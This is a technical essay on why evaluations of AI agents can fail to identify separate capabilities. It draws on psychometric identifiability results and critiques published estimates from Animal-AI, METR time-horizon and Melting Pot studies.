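An agent that can't steer to a reward in plain view gives almost no evidence about whether it keeps track of hidden ones, and more tests with hidden rewards would not help. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (Gu and Xu, 2017) defines a model's parameters as *identifiable* if any two different sets of values give different probabilities to at least one pattern of results. If two sets give the same probability to every pattern, Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same likelihood, so the tests don't change their relative probability.

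Having too little data is a different problem from having a capability that isn't identifiable. When a capability is identifiable, its posterior keeps narrowing as results come in, and the standard deviation roughly halves each time the number of tests quadruples. When it isn't, the posterior narrows for a while and then stops. Burden and colleagues attribute a persistently wide posterior to too few instances or to a capability or bias missing from the layout. They don't mention that the posterior can also stay wide when the layout is complete and there are plenty of instances, but of the wrong kind.

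### Two parts and one result

Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time on a task that requires it to see a reward and then reach it. If the layout multiplies the two chances, this result fits a 0.8 chance of seeing and a 0.5 chance of reaching, but also 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 1. After 10,000 tests, the analyst knows the success rate to within about one percentage point, but the chance of seeing the reward could still be anything from 0.4 to 1.

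If every pair of chances was equally likely beforehand, the posterior for each part settles at a mean of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and more such tests don't narrow it further. Both parts get the same estimate, even if the agent sees perfectly and steers badly.

A task instance that isolates one part resolves the ambiguity. If the reward is too large to miss, an agent that succeeds half the time must have a 0.5 chance of reaching it, so its chance of seeing the ordinary reward is 0.8. Partial isolation also works, because the logistic curve predicts the effect of changing one demand. Moving the reward two units closer raises a 0.5 chance of reaching it to 0.88, and a 0.8 chance to 0.97. The agent's overall success rate would rise from 40% to 70% if reaching was the weaker part, but only to 48% if seeing was. A few dozen tests would usually be enough to show which part is weaker.

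A 70% success rate is stronger evidence than a 48% one. An agent can't succeed more often than it sees the reward, so a 70% rate rules out a 0.5 chance of seeing it, whatever the shape of the curve. A 48% rate could mean that the agent is weak at seeing the reward, or that it is weak at reaching it and its success at reaching depends less on distance than the layout assumes.

Changing both demands together doesn't work. Suppose distant rewards are always small, so that the two demands, coded on the same scale, both equal d on every instance. With abilities a and b, the chance of success is

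σ(a − d) × σ(b − d) = 1 / (1 + e^d × (e^−a + e^−b) + e^2d × e^−(a + b))

Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged at every value of d. The results can show that the agent has one ability of 1 and another of 4, but not which is which. The posterior then has two peaks, and averaging over them gives an estimate of 2.5 ± 1.5 for each ability, which makes the agent look mediocre at both. Some of the demands duplicate each other in the cooperative games that Tešić and colleagues applied the method to.

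### Results from psychometrics

People who design school tests have studied this problem for decades. *Cognitive diagnosis models* infer which skills a student has, treating each skill as simply present or absent. The analyst writes a table called a Q-matrix, with a row for each test item, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. In the most widely used non-compensatory version, the DINA model (short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate"), a student with all the required skills passes an item except for an occasional slip. A student who lacks any of them passes only by guessing:

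chance of passing = 1 − slip, with every required skill

chance of passing = guess, otherwise

A test may be unable to distinguish two students with different skills, even if the analyst knows every slip and guess rate. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013), in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, consider a test with two items, one that requires skill 1 and another that requires skills 1 and 2. A student without skill 1 can only guess at both items, so the results give no information about skill 2, and any decision about whether the student has it depends entirely on the prior. Similarly, if an agent cannot steer, testing it with a visible reward and then a hidden one gives no information about whether it has the additional skill needed to find the hidden reward.

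The problem spreads as skills are added. Take three items, requiring skill 1, skills 1 and 2, and skills 2 and 3. There are eight possible profiles, but the test can sort them into only five groups:

| Profiles the test cannot tell apart | Items passed without slips or guesses |
|---|---|
| No skills; skill 2 only; skill 3 only | None |
| Skill 1 only; skills 1 and 3 | The item for skill 1 |
| Skills 1 and 2 | The items for skill 1 and for skills 1 and 2 |
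| Skills 2 and 3 | The item for skills 2 and 3 |
| All three skills | All |

Zhang and colleagues find these groups by listing every profile, working out the answers a test-taker with that profile would give without slips or guesses, and grouping the profiles whose answers match. Two profiles are distinguishable only if these answers differ on at least one item. The test can therefore separate all the profiles only if it contains, for each skill, an item that requires that skill alone.

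Many real tests do not meet this condition, and Zhang and colleagues say that meeting it is often infeasible. They describe a well-known set of data on fraction subtraction, for which the DINA model often estimates that students who got every item wrong have most of the skills. The model may be wrong about how students subtract fractions. But a test without enough single-skill items could also produce such estimates, because one missing skill can explain every failure, and the estimates for the other skills then depend on the prior.

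Usually the analyst must also estimate the slip and guess rates, along with the share of students who have each profile. Gu and Xu proved exactly when a test makes this possible under the DINA model:

- Each skill has at least one item that requires it alone.
- At least three items require each skill.
- After the analyst sets aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining items.

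In the simplest case, a test of one skill, two items are too few because there are more unknowns than independent numbers in the results. The five unknowns are each item's slip rate and guess rate, and the share of students with the skill. The results supply only three independent numbers, since the frequencies of the four patterns of passes and failures add up to 1. With three items there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

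It is less obvious why the remaining items must differ. Gu and Xu simulated a test of two skills with ten items, in which one item required skill 1, one required skill 2, and the other eight required both. The eight combined items separate students with both skills from everyone else, but they don't distinguish among the rest, which leaves four equations for five unknowns. With 200 simulated students, two best-fitting solutions had exactly the same likelihood, but one gave guess rates of 0.17 and 0.20 for the two single-skill items, and the other gave 0.26 and 0.11. With 100,000 students, two solutions again had identical likelihoods, one with the true guess rates of 0.20 and 0.20 and the other with 0.32 and 0.05.

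Later work has extended these results. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) covers the case where an analyst must infer from the results which items require which skills. With K skills, this takes at least K + ⌈log₂K⌉ + 1 items, so eight skills need at least 12. An older, more general theorem required 17. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023) shows that the same conditions hold when an item has more than two possible scores. *Constructive Q-Matrix Identifiability via Novel Tensor Unfolding* also relies on single-skill items and adds the mild requirement that a student's chance of success on such an item must depend on the skill.

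Measurement layouts have continuous abilities, and the most similar model in psychometrics is a product model that Sympson proposed in 1978. As *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt* describes, the model multiplies a separate logistic curve for each ability, so a student's chance of answering an item correctly can't exceed the smallest factor. The formula is nearly the same as a layout's, but the difficulties are unknown and notoriously hard to estimate. To make the model identifiable, psychometricians restrict in advance which items depend on which abilities, much as a Q-matrix does. With that restriction, Wang and Nydick (2015), in *Comparing Two Algorithms for Calibrating the Restricted Non-Compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model*, could estimate it from as few as 1,000 simulated people. They advise caution with one of their two algorithms when abilities are highly correlated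 and items depend on several of them.

Of these conditions, only the need for single-skill items carries over to a layout for one agent, because it arises even when the analyst knows everything about the items. The other two apply when each item's slip and guess rates must be estimated, and a layout replaces those rates with a formula based on observed demands. The formula greatly reduces the amount of data required, but the analyst has to assume what a psychometrician would estimate.

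When abilities are continuous, whether an instance tests only one skill also depends on the agent. A very near reward is a good test of eyesight for an agent that navigates well. But Sparklemotion, the erratic Animal-AI competitor, has an estimated navigation ability of 0.40, and the layout gives it only a 60% chance of navigating to a reward at distance 0. Under these assumptions, no arena can test this agent's eyesight without also testing its navigation.

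### Where the scale starts and how steep the curve is

In the Rasch model of item response theory, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. *Identification and Interpretation of the Completely Oblique Rasch Bifactor Model* explains that analysts typically fix the scale's zero point by setting the average ability to zero. A layout doesn't need this convention because the analyst observes the demands, such as a reward's distance in metres, so their values can't be shifted.

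The problem returns if the analyst adds an intercept to the curve, for instance to allow for tasks that are easier than their demands suggest:

chance = σ(capability − demand + intercept)

A capability of 2.5 with an intercept of 0 gives the same predictions as a capability of 1.5 with an intercept of 1. Observed demands therefore determine the scale only if the analyst also fixes the intercept. The baseline α in Prunty and colleagues' formula for language models creates the same problem. Raising every capability by 1 and lowering α by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so only a constraint or a prior can determine the capabilities' overall level.

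If a bias has the same effect in every test, the analyst can't distinguish it from ability. For example, if every reward in the Animal-AI tests were on the right, the analyst could learn only the sum of navigation ability and left-right bias. Placing rewards on both sides lets the analyst estimate the two separately.

The steepness of the curve raises a similar question. Let k be the slope:

chance = σ(k × (capability − demand))

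Suppose all the tests have the same demand and the agent passes 73% of them. Then k could be 1 and the capability one unit above the demand, or k could be 10 and the capability only a tenth of a unit above it. A second level of demand settles the matter. If the agent passes 88% of tests at demand 1 and 12% at demand 3, taking the logarithm of the odds gives two equations:

k × (capability − 1) = 2

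k × (capability − 3) = −2

Subtracting one equation from the other gives k = 2, and the capability is then 2. With a third level, the analyst could check whether the curve is logistic.

Estimating the slope k also requires demands on both sides of the capability, close enough to it that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. If the agent passes everything up to demand 2 and fails everything from demand 3 up, any sufficiently steep curve that crosses 50% between 2 and 3 fits the results. Tests exactly at the capability don't help estimate the slope, because the chance of passing there is 50% for every value of k.

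Burden and colleagues avoid the issue by fixing the slope at 1, so their choice of units becomes an assumption about how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. In their Animal-AI Olympics layout, the chance of navigating successfully probably falls from 88% to 12% as the distance increases by 40 arena units. Their object permanence layout uses the same formula, but its distances run up to 56 and are apparently in arena units already, so the same fall happens over only 4 units. There is no obvious reason why navigation success should fall ten times more sharply with distance in one set of tests than in the other.

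### What the published estimates reveal

Comparing the spread of each posterior with the spread of its prior is a simple way to see how much the analyst learned from the tests. The table does this for some of Burden and colleagues' published estimates. The prior spreads are calculated from the printed ranges, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Quantity | Agent | Prior standard deviation | Posterior standard deviation | Variance removed |
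|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-left bias | Juohmaru | 1.00 | 0.85 | 28% |
| Visual ability | Juohmaru | 0.55 | 0.44 | 36% |
| Navigation ability | Juohmaru | 1.53 | 1.08 | 50% |
| Visual ability | Trrrrr | 0.55 | 0.08 | 98% |
| Ramp ability | Simulated agent 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0% |
| Object permanence | Simulated agent 23 | 14 | 11 | 38% |
| Object permanence | Simulated agent 21 | 14 | 23 | None (wider than the prior) |

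The test results poorly determine the biases of nearly all 68 competition agents. Most of the posteriors have a standard deviation between about 0.65 and 1.0, compared with 1 for the prior. If Juohmaru's posterior is bell-shaped, the results alone would have located its bias only to within about 1.6 units of distance, less precisely than the prior. Thursday's estimated bias of 1.14 is the largest among these agents, but the results alone would have put it at about 2.7 ± 1.2, and the prior pulled it more than halfway back to zero. The layout makes bias identifiable because rewards appear on both sides, so the imprecision is mostly due to too few tests.

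The estimate of Juohmaru's navigation ability is also less certain than one might expect from 69 tests. Its standard deviation is 1.08, but it would have been about 0.24 if every test had measured navigation alone, at a distance where the agent succeeded half the time. Most of the potential information was lost because some tests were too easy or too hard, and because it was unclear whether a failure was due to eyesight, steering or noise.

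Simulated agent 2 passes half of all instances at random. After 2,188 tests, its posterior for ramp ability is still as wide as the uniform prior, and so is its posterior for lava ability, at 0.28. More tests would not narrow either one. The layout multiplies the chance of success calculated from the task's features by one minus the noise level. The estimated noise level is 0.98, so the capabilities have almost no effect on the predictions. This is the correct result, because the agent's successes have nothing to do with lava or ramps.

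Agent 3 passes 10% of instances at random, so its results are like those of the student who got every item wrong. Because the model multiplies its parts, a single very weak ability is enough to explain nearly uniform failure. The layout estimated the agent's flat navigation ability at 7.6 on a scale that runs to 56. Its estimates for ramp and lava ability were 0.48 ± 0.30 and 0.50 ± 0.29, the same as the prior.

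Agent 23 passes the basic and cup tasks but fails the grid and chick tasks. The layout attributes these failures to platforms, so they provide no evidence about the agent's object permanence. The cup tasks show only that its object permanence is comfortably above their demand of 8. The published estimate of 33 ± 11 is best read as "at least 12", since a uniform distribution from 12 to 50 would have a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 11.

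Agent 21, which passes only the basic and grid tasks, has an object permanence of 25 ± 23. On a scale from 0 to 50, the standard deviation can be at most 25, and only if half the draws are at 0 and half at 50. Nearly all of this agent's draws must therefore lie near one end of the scale or the other, with almost none near the average. In some draws the agent tracks hidden objects very well, and in the rest it can barely track them at all. Agent 26, at 27 ± 22, looks much the same. Either two very different profiles explain the results about equally well, or the two chains got stuck in different places. Burden and colleagues do not report R-hat, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

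#### What the noise level measures

The meaning of every noise level in the study depends on the noise term's constant, ν, which is one minus the agent's average success rate. For agent 3, ν is 0.9, so noise pulls its predicted success rate towards 90%, even though it succeeds only 10% of the time. Its estimated noise level is 0.11, so noise contributes 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099 to the predicted success rate, which accounts for all of the agent's successes.

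The formula limits the noise level of an agent that passes 10% of its tests. Noise alone gives the agent a chance of passing each instance equal to noise level × ν. This chance can't be much more than 10%, so the noise level can't be much above 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. A similar limit applies to an agent that passes 90% of its tests. Agents 2, 3 and 5 pass or fail purely at random, with pass rates of 50%, 10% and 90%, and their noise levels are 0.98, 0.11 and 0.03.

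The noise level therefore doesn't measure how much of an agent's behaviour the task features fail to explain, except perhaps among agents with success rates near 50%. Some of the low noise levels at the top and bottom of the Animal-AI Olympics table come from the formula and would appear no matter how erratic those agents were. If ν were the average success rate itself, a noise level of 1 would describe any purely random agent exactly.

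The estimates suggest that the printed formula is not a misprint. Agent 4, the random walker, passes 3% of its tests, and its noise level is 0.03, which is again the value at which noise accounts for every success (0.03 × 0.97). These figures fit the printed formula and would be a strange coincidence if it were a misprint. Burden and colleagues planned to release their code on publication, and it should show which formula they used.

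#### What a perfect agent could score

The slope of 1 also limits the success rates the layout can predict for strong agents. Suppose an agent has the highest possible abilities, 5.3 for navigation and 1.9 for vision, with no bias or noise. When the smallest reward is straight ahead at the greatest distance, each ability only equals its demand, so the predicted chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On the easiest instance, the predicted chance is 0.87.

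Five of the 68 competition agents passed 68 of the 69 tests. Even if every test had been the easiest possible, the best agent that the layout can describe would have done this about once in 2,000 attempts. The layout can't represent an agent that reliably succeeds close to the edge of the tested range, and fitting it to such an agent pushes both abilities to the top of their scales. The priors don't cause this limitation, because they allow the maximum abilities.

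### Ceilings

Trrrrr's visual ability is estimated at 1.85 ± 0.08 on a scale that ends at 1.9. This is one of the narrowest posteriors in the study. The test results rule out low values, because the agent saw nearly everything put in front of it, but only the prior rules out values above 1.9. If the scale had run to 10, the posterior would probably have spread over much of the added range, because no test was hard enough to exclude the higher values. A narrow posterior at the top of a scale therefore gives only a lower bound on the capability, and one at the bottom gives only an upper bound.

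Ceiling effects also make each test less informative. The information one test gives about a capability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when the demand matches the capability, and about 0.018 when the capability is four units above the demand. One well-matched test therefore gives about as much information as 14 tests that are four units too easy.

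The same difficulty affects the measurement of the strongest language models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person. This is close to a layout with a single task feature, in which task length is the demand and the time horizon is the capability. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could therefore say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

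Estimates beyond the longest tasks can change greatly with small changes in the results. Suppose a model completes 90% of two-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks, the longest available. A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length through these two points reaches 50% at about 86 hours. If the model had completed 75% of the eight-hour tasks, the estimate would be 32 hours, and if it had completed 85%, about 1,450 hours. A few lucky or unlucky runs could easily move the rate by five percentage points. Extrapolation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape at untested lengths.

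With only one feature, an analyst can spot a ceiling effect because the model rarely fails. In a layout with several capabilities, an agent may fail often and still be at the ceiling on one of them. Agent 6, the simulated agent that usually fails when there is lava, passed only 53% of its tests, but its estimates for vision and flat navigation were both at the top of their scales.

### Remedies and their costs

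The most reliable remedy is to add control instances, in which every demand but one is very low. They satisfy the single-skill condition and let the analyst draw conclusions without relying on the exact shape of the curves. In the object permanence battery, 1,602 of the 2,188 instances don't require object permanence at all. But some capabilities can't be tested alone. To show object permanence, an agent has to remember a hidden object for at least a moment and then go to it, so the analyst can only make the other demands as light as possible.

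Control instances cannot show how capabilities combine. If the agent is certain to succeed at all but one part of a task, multiplying the parts' success probabilities gives the same prediction as taking the smallest. To tell which rule is right, the analyst also needs instances that are demanding in two or more ways at once. With seven capabilities and five levels of each demand, varying one demand at a time takes 29 kinds of instance, while trying every combination takes 78,125.

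Harder instances raise a ceiling, but someone has to build them and check that they are solvable. When tasks are measured by human working time, timing a 40-hour task even once takes a skilled person 40 hours. Choosing instances to suit the agent saves some of this work. *Optimal Item Calibration for Computerized Achievement Tests* (Ul Hassan and Miller, 2019) describes school tests that give harder questions to students who answer correctly, and cites an estimate that such tests can need as few as half the items of a fixed test. These tests require a bank of items whose difficulty is already known. A layout gets difficulties from the features of the task, so it could be used to choose the next instance without that preparation. Some instances should still be well below the agent's estimated capability and some well above it, because matching every instance to that estimate would leave the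 slope undetermined.

Fixing a parameter requires no extra test runs and makes the remaining quantities identifiable, which is why Burden and colleagues fix the slope and Prunty and colleagues fix the weights of their capabilities. If the fixed value is wrong, the estimates will be wrong too, and the posterior will not reveal the error. The analyst can refit the layout with several plausible values and report how much the capability estimates change. For the Animal-AI layouts, slopes of 1 and 10 per unit would be an obvious pair to try.

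An informative prior is a softer version of the same thing. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* notes that maximum likelihood alone is inadequate for fitting item response models, partly because some of their parameters are unidentifiable, and it uses Bayesian priors to stabilize the estimates. Priors keep the estimates reasonable but add no evidence from the tests. Suppose the analyst believes beforehand that most agents see well. For the agent with a 40% success rate, the posterior will favour a 0.8 chance of seeing and a 0.5 chance of reaching over the reverse, and if that is wrong, more tests of the same kind can't correct it. Anyone who reports such an estimate should say where the prior came from.

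Pooling agents is more promising for quantities that the agents might share. An analyst could keep a separate profile for each of the 68 competition agents but estimate a single slope for navigation from all 4,692 results. Each agent's estimates would then depend somewhat on which other agents took part, which Burden and colleagues avoided by fitting each agent separately. The analyst would also have to assume that a common slope is reasonable. Agents that differ only slightly, such as the eleven with nearly identical profiles, would add less information than their number suggests. Gu and Xu's simulation of 100,000 students shows that pooling can't make up for a test with the wrong items.

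Comparing each posterior with its prior takes almost no effort, and researchers could do it for every published profile. The comparison would have flagged the biases in the Olympics study and the object permanence of agent 21. It requires the prior that the analyst actually used, which isn't always the printed one, as the flat navigation ability in the object permanence layout shows. It should also come with plots. A histogram shows whether a posterior is crowded against the end of its scale or split between two peaks, and a plot of one capability against another shows trade-offs like the one between seeing and reaching, where the draws would lie along a curve.

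The analyst can do some of the work before any agent takes a test. To adapt Zhang and colleagues' sorting procedure to layouts, the analyst computes the predicted chances of success on every planned instance for a wide range of profiles, then looks for very different profiles with nearly the same predictions. The analyst can also generate results from known profiles and check whether the layout recovers them, as Prunty and colleagues did with simulated agents. If it doesn't, the instances are still easy to change.

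All these checks assume that the layout's formulas are correct. For agent 15, one of the "fraudsters", the estimate of object permanence is 50 ± 1.5, which is far narrower than the prior but entirely wrong.

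## What did the method show about cooperation among agents?

The agents in the Animal-AI studies acted alone, so their profiles don't cover how they deal with others. Tešić and colleagues applied measurement layouts to Melting Pot, a suite of games in which several agents share a small two-dimensional world and each collects its own rewards. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the suite to test how agents cope with unfamiliar social situations, where trust, forgiveness and reciprocity seem to matter.

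### The games and the contest

A Melting Pot *scenario* combines a *substrate*, the physical environment and its rules, with a *background population* of ready-made agents. The agents being tested, the *focal population*, can train in the substrate but meet the background agents only in the test. In a *resident* scenario, the focal agents are the majority and background agents visit them, while in a *visitor* scenario, the focal agents are the minority and have to fit in.

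*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition on four substrates. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. In Allelopathic Harvest, berries ripen faster when the agents agree on one colour to plant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, agents collect resources that commit them to cooperating or defecting, then look for a partner. In Territory, they claim walls and can attack one another. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios that the teams could not study beforehand. An entry's score was the average reward of its own agents, scaled so that 1 matched the best published baseline. Eight teams scored above 1. The winning team used hand-written rules for each substrate and no learning.

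The score doesn't measure what happens to the background agents. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left them with low rewards, and in one game two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. A layout fitted to these scores therefore estimates how well agents earn rewards for themselves, even at others' expense, in scenarios that are supposed to require cooperation.

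### A first attempt

Trivedi and colleagues' report on the contest included a small layout with eight capabilities, one for each substrate and one each for resident scenarios, visitor scenarios, defence and flexibility. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team fitted it separately to eight entries, using 90% of the scenarios to predict the other 10%, and did this three times. They compared its predictions with those from each entry's average score and from XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. The table gives the mean squared errors as printed.

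| Entry | Average score | Layout | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1, entry 3 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Team 2, entry 6 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Team 3, entry 12 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Team 4, entry 16 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Team 5, entry 8 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Team 6, entry 10 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Team 8, entry 18 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Team 11, entry 26 | 0.120 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
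| Printed mean | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

The 0.120 for Team 11 is probably a misprint for 0.012, since the first column averages 0.042 only with the smaller figure. With that correction, the layout tied with the average on Team 11, where it otherwise appears to do best. That leaves six clear wins over the average and two ties.

XGBoost predicted scores more accurately than the layout for every entry, but it was trained on all eight entries at once. When it predicted one entry's score in a scenario, its training data usually included other entries' scores in that scenario. Each layout was fitted to only one entry's results, from about 46 scenarios.

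### The 2025 layout

Tešić and colleagues used more of the contest's data and concentrated on social abilities. They had 26 entries: 18 had played every scenario 80 times, and eight weaker ones had played each 20 times. The researchers averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. This gave 816 scores for each of the 18 entries (16 per scenario) and 204 for each of the weaker ones. They used a regression to check for a trend from the first episode to the last and found none, so the averaging did not hide any learning during the test.

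The contest's organisers had marked which of 16 demands each scenario made. Some demands always occurred together, so Tešić and colleagues kept one from each such group, leaving 13. They then dropped every demand that was associated with higher scores, reasoning that a demand should make a task harder. Seven remained: being a visitor, treating newcomers well, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

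Because the demands are yes/no, each capability, θ, is a probability, like the lava capability in the object permanence layout. One further quantity, the base chance ρ (rho), applies wherever a demand is absent:

factor for demand j = θ_j if the scenario has the demand, ρ if it doesn't

expected score Λ = the product of the seven factors

observed score ~ Beta(Λ × s, (1 − Λ) × s)

The last line uses a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1, with an average of Λ. The parameter *s* controls how tightly the scores cluster round that average. With Λ at 0.3 and *s* at 15, about the value estimated for the contest's best entry, the standard deviation is 0.11. Each θ has a uniform prior. The prior for ρ is weighted towards high values, with an average of 0.83, because Tešić and colleagues expected entries to do well when a scenario made no social demands.

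The formula does not match that expectation. A scenario with none of the seven demands still has seven factors, all equal to the base chance ρ, so its expected score is ρ⁷. A base chance of 0.95 gives an expected score of 0.70. The estimated base chances, about 0.74 to 0.85, look high but give expected scores of only 0.12 to 0.33 in such a scenario. The prior has the same problem, since it implies an average score of 0.42 in a scenario without demands, not 0.83.

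The abilities are also hard to interpret on their own. When a demand appears, θ replaces one ρ, so the expected score changes by a factor of θ/ρ. An entry that the demand doesn't affect therefore gets a θ equal to its base chance, not 1, and a θ higher than ρ means the demand makes the scenario easier. Burden and colleagues' formula for lava avoids these problems because an absent obstacle contributes a factor of 1. If a layout multiplied a single base chance by one such factor per demand, the base chance would be the expected score when no demands are present.

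### Predicting scores

Tešić and colleagues fitted a layout to 80% of each entry's blocks and predicted its scores on the rest. They compared these predictions with the entry's average score and with the predictions of three assessors trained on the same seven demands: linear regression, XGBoost and TabPFN, a neural network built for small tables of data. They measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE) and *R²*, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. Always predicting the average gives an *R²* of about 0.

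For most entries, the layouts and the assessors were more accurate than predicting the average. XGBoost and TabPFN were slightly more accurate than the layouts, and linear regression was about as accurate as the layouts. The results appear only as a plot, and the paper is inconsistent about the exceptions. The main text names one entry from Team 12 and one from Team 11, while the caption names a different entry from Team 11. No model predicted well for several entries, and Tešić and colleagues discuss profiles only where the layout's R² was above 0.25. This cut-off is lenient because an R² of 0.25 corresponds to an RMSE only 13% lower than that from predicting the average.

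It isn't surprising that the layout and linear regression did about equally well. Taking logarithms of the expected score gives

log Λ = 7 log ρ + the sum of log(θ_j / ρ) over the demands present

This layout is a regression with one constant and seven coefficients, the same number as the linear regression. It differs mainly in that it works on a logarithmic scale and no θ can exceed 1. With yes/no demands, it seems open to Tešić and colleagues' own objection to regression coefficients, that they depend on the mix of tests. It also cannot extrapolate to a harder version of a demand, because it treats all scenarios with the same tags as equally difficult.

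The prediction test was also easier than it looks. The training set for a full entry had 653 rows and the test set had 163. Each scenario supplies 16 rows, and 653 is not a multiple of 16, so the split cannot have kept scenarios whole. If the split was random, almost every test row had about a dozen rows from the same scenario in the training set. The layout was then predicting another five episodes of a game already in its training data, against the same background population. The small 2023 test was stricter in this respect because it had one row per scenario, so the held-out scenarios were new to the layout, but it had only about 15 predictions per entry.

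Repeated blocks also make the estimates look more certain than they are. The layout treats the 653 blocks as independent evidence, but any feature of a scenario that the tags miss affects all its blocks in the same way. The published interval for the best entry's reciprocity runs from 0.38 to 0.45. In the worst case, where blocks from the same scenario are nearly identical, it should be about 3.6 times as wide, or roughly 0.29 to 0.55.

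Holding out whole scenarios would test how agents cope with other agents they haven't met, which Melting Pot was designed to measure. It would also show whether the tags carry any information across scenarios.

### Who scored well, and where

Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries showed more convention following and reciprocity. They suggest that several leading entries gained their advantage where cooperation wasn't beneficial, and so exploited a weakness in the contest.

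The base chance partly measures overall score, because it appears in the prediction for every scenario that lacks at least one demand. If all of an entry's scores doubled, the layout could fit them by raising ρ and every θ by 10%. So a high base chance shows little about where an entry did well unless it is read together with the abilities, which the table lists alongside it for three entries. The first three rows are published averages, and the last three are calculated from them.

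| | Team 1, entry 3 | Team 5, entry 9 | Team 11, entry 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base chance ρ | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Reciprocity θ | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Convention following θ | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Expected score, no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Expected score, reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Expected score, reciprocity and convention following | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Team 1's entry won the contest, and Trivedi and colleagues describe Team 11 as low-performing. In scenarios without demands, the winner's expected score is more than twice Team 11's. When a scenario demands both reciprocity and convention following, the two are level, and Team 5's entry is well ahead of both. This supports Tešić and colleagues' reading. But in scenarios that demand only reciprocity, Team 11 is still expected to score less than the winner despite its higher reciprocity, because its general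 level is so much lower.

Team 1's profile is unusually easy to check because its agents follow written rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma arena, they prefer the red resources, which stand for defection, take green ones only if they see no red, and then approach the nearest available player. The rules don't depend on how that player has behaved. Some of the background agents cooperate until another player defects on them, then retaliate for the rest of the game. So it makes sense that Team 1's three entries have the lowest reciprocity of all 26, between 0.41 and 0.42.

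Those three entries have estimates within 0.04 of each other for teaching, forgiveness, newcomers, time pressure and reciprocity, but their estimates for convention following are 0.57, 0.61 and 0.44. Team 1 submitted two versions of its rules for Allelopathic Harvest, one preferring red berries and one preferring green, and the planted colour is a convention in that game. The 0.44 probably belongs to the entry that used a different version from the other two. If so, the layout detected a real change in behaviour and attributed it to a sensible ability.

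The winner's visitor ability, 0.97, is above its base chance, so the layout predicts that it scores 16% higher when its agents are visitors. Being a visitor is therefore hardly a demand on them. The estimate is close to the maximum of 1, so the true advantage may be larger than the formula allows.

### What the tags stand for

The method could not separate some of the abilities it estimated. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism are tagged in exactly the same scenarios, as are teaching and sanctioning. Tešić and colleagues kept the labels "time pressure" and "teaching", but the results would have been identical under the other labels. Team 1's time pressure ability of 0.39 could mean that its agents are poor at one of the three demands in that group and perfect at the others, or moderately good at all three, with abilities of about 0.73. More episodes of the same scenarios would not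 show which is true, because the three demands always occur together.

The choice of demands raises a further problem. Tešić and colleagues selected them by their correlation with the scores of the 18 main entries, then used them to explain those same scores. They dropped any tag that correlated with high scores before fitting the layout, so the remaining tags were bound to look like sources of difficulty. If none of the 13 distinct tags had anything to do with difficulty, about half would still correlate negatively with the scores by chance, and seven did. The tags may well track difficulty better than chance, but the number that correlated negatively is not evidence of this.

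The substrates could easily produce such correlations. There are only four, and they differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to cooperation, such as how hard it is to find resources. A tag that occurs mostly in one hard substrate will look like a demand. In the 2023 analysis, two of the three most useful features for XGBoost were substrates (the third was being a visitor). The 2025 layout doesn't include substrates, so their effects have to be absorbed by the abilities or the unexplained spread.

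Tešić and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call their list of demands sparse and partly redundant, note that rare demands leave wide posteriors, and say they had too little data to include substrates, which they would like to add as biases. They also studied only one set of games. For future contests, they recommend demands that don't duplicate each other, occur in more scenarios, and ideally correlate negatively with performance. They add that a positively correlated tag might still represent an ability if inverted.

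The recommendation about negative correlation is sound as a check on tags chosen beforehand, but risky as a filter because it removes exactly the cases that would reveal bad tagging. For the contest itself, Trivedi and colleagues suggest ranking entries by substrate, varying the scenarios more, and measuring what happens to the background agents. The last change would probably most improve a profile that claims to describe prosocial abilities.

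### Tags fixed in advance

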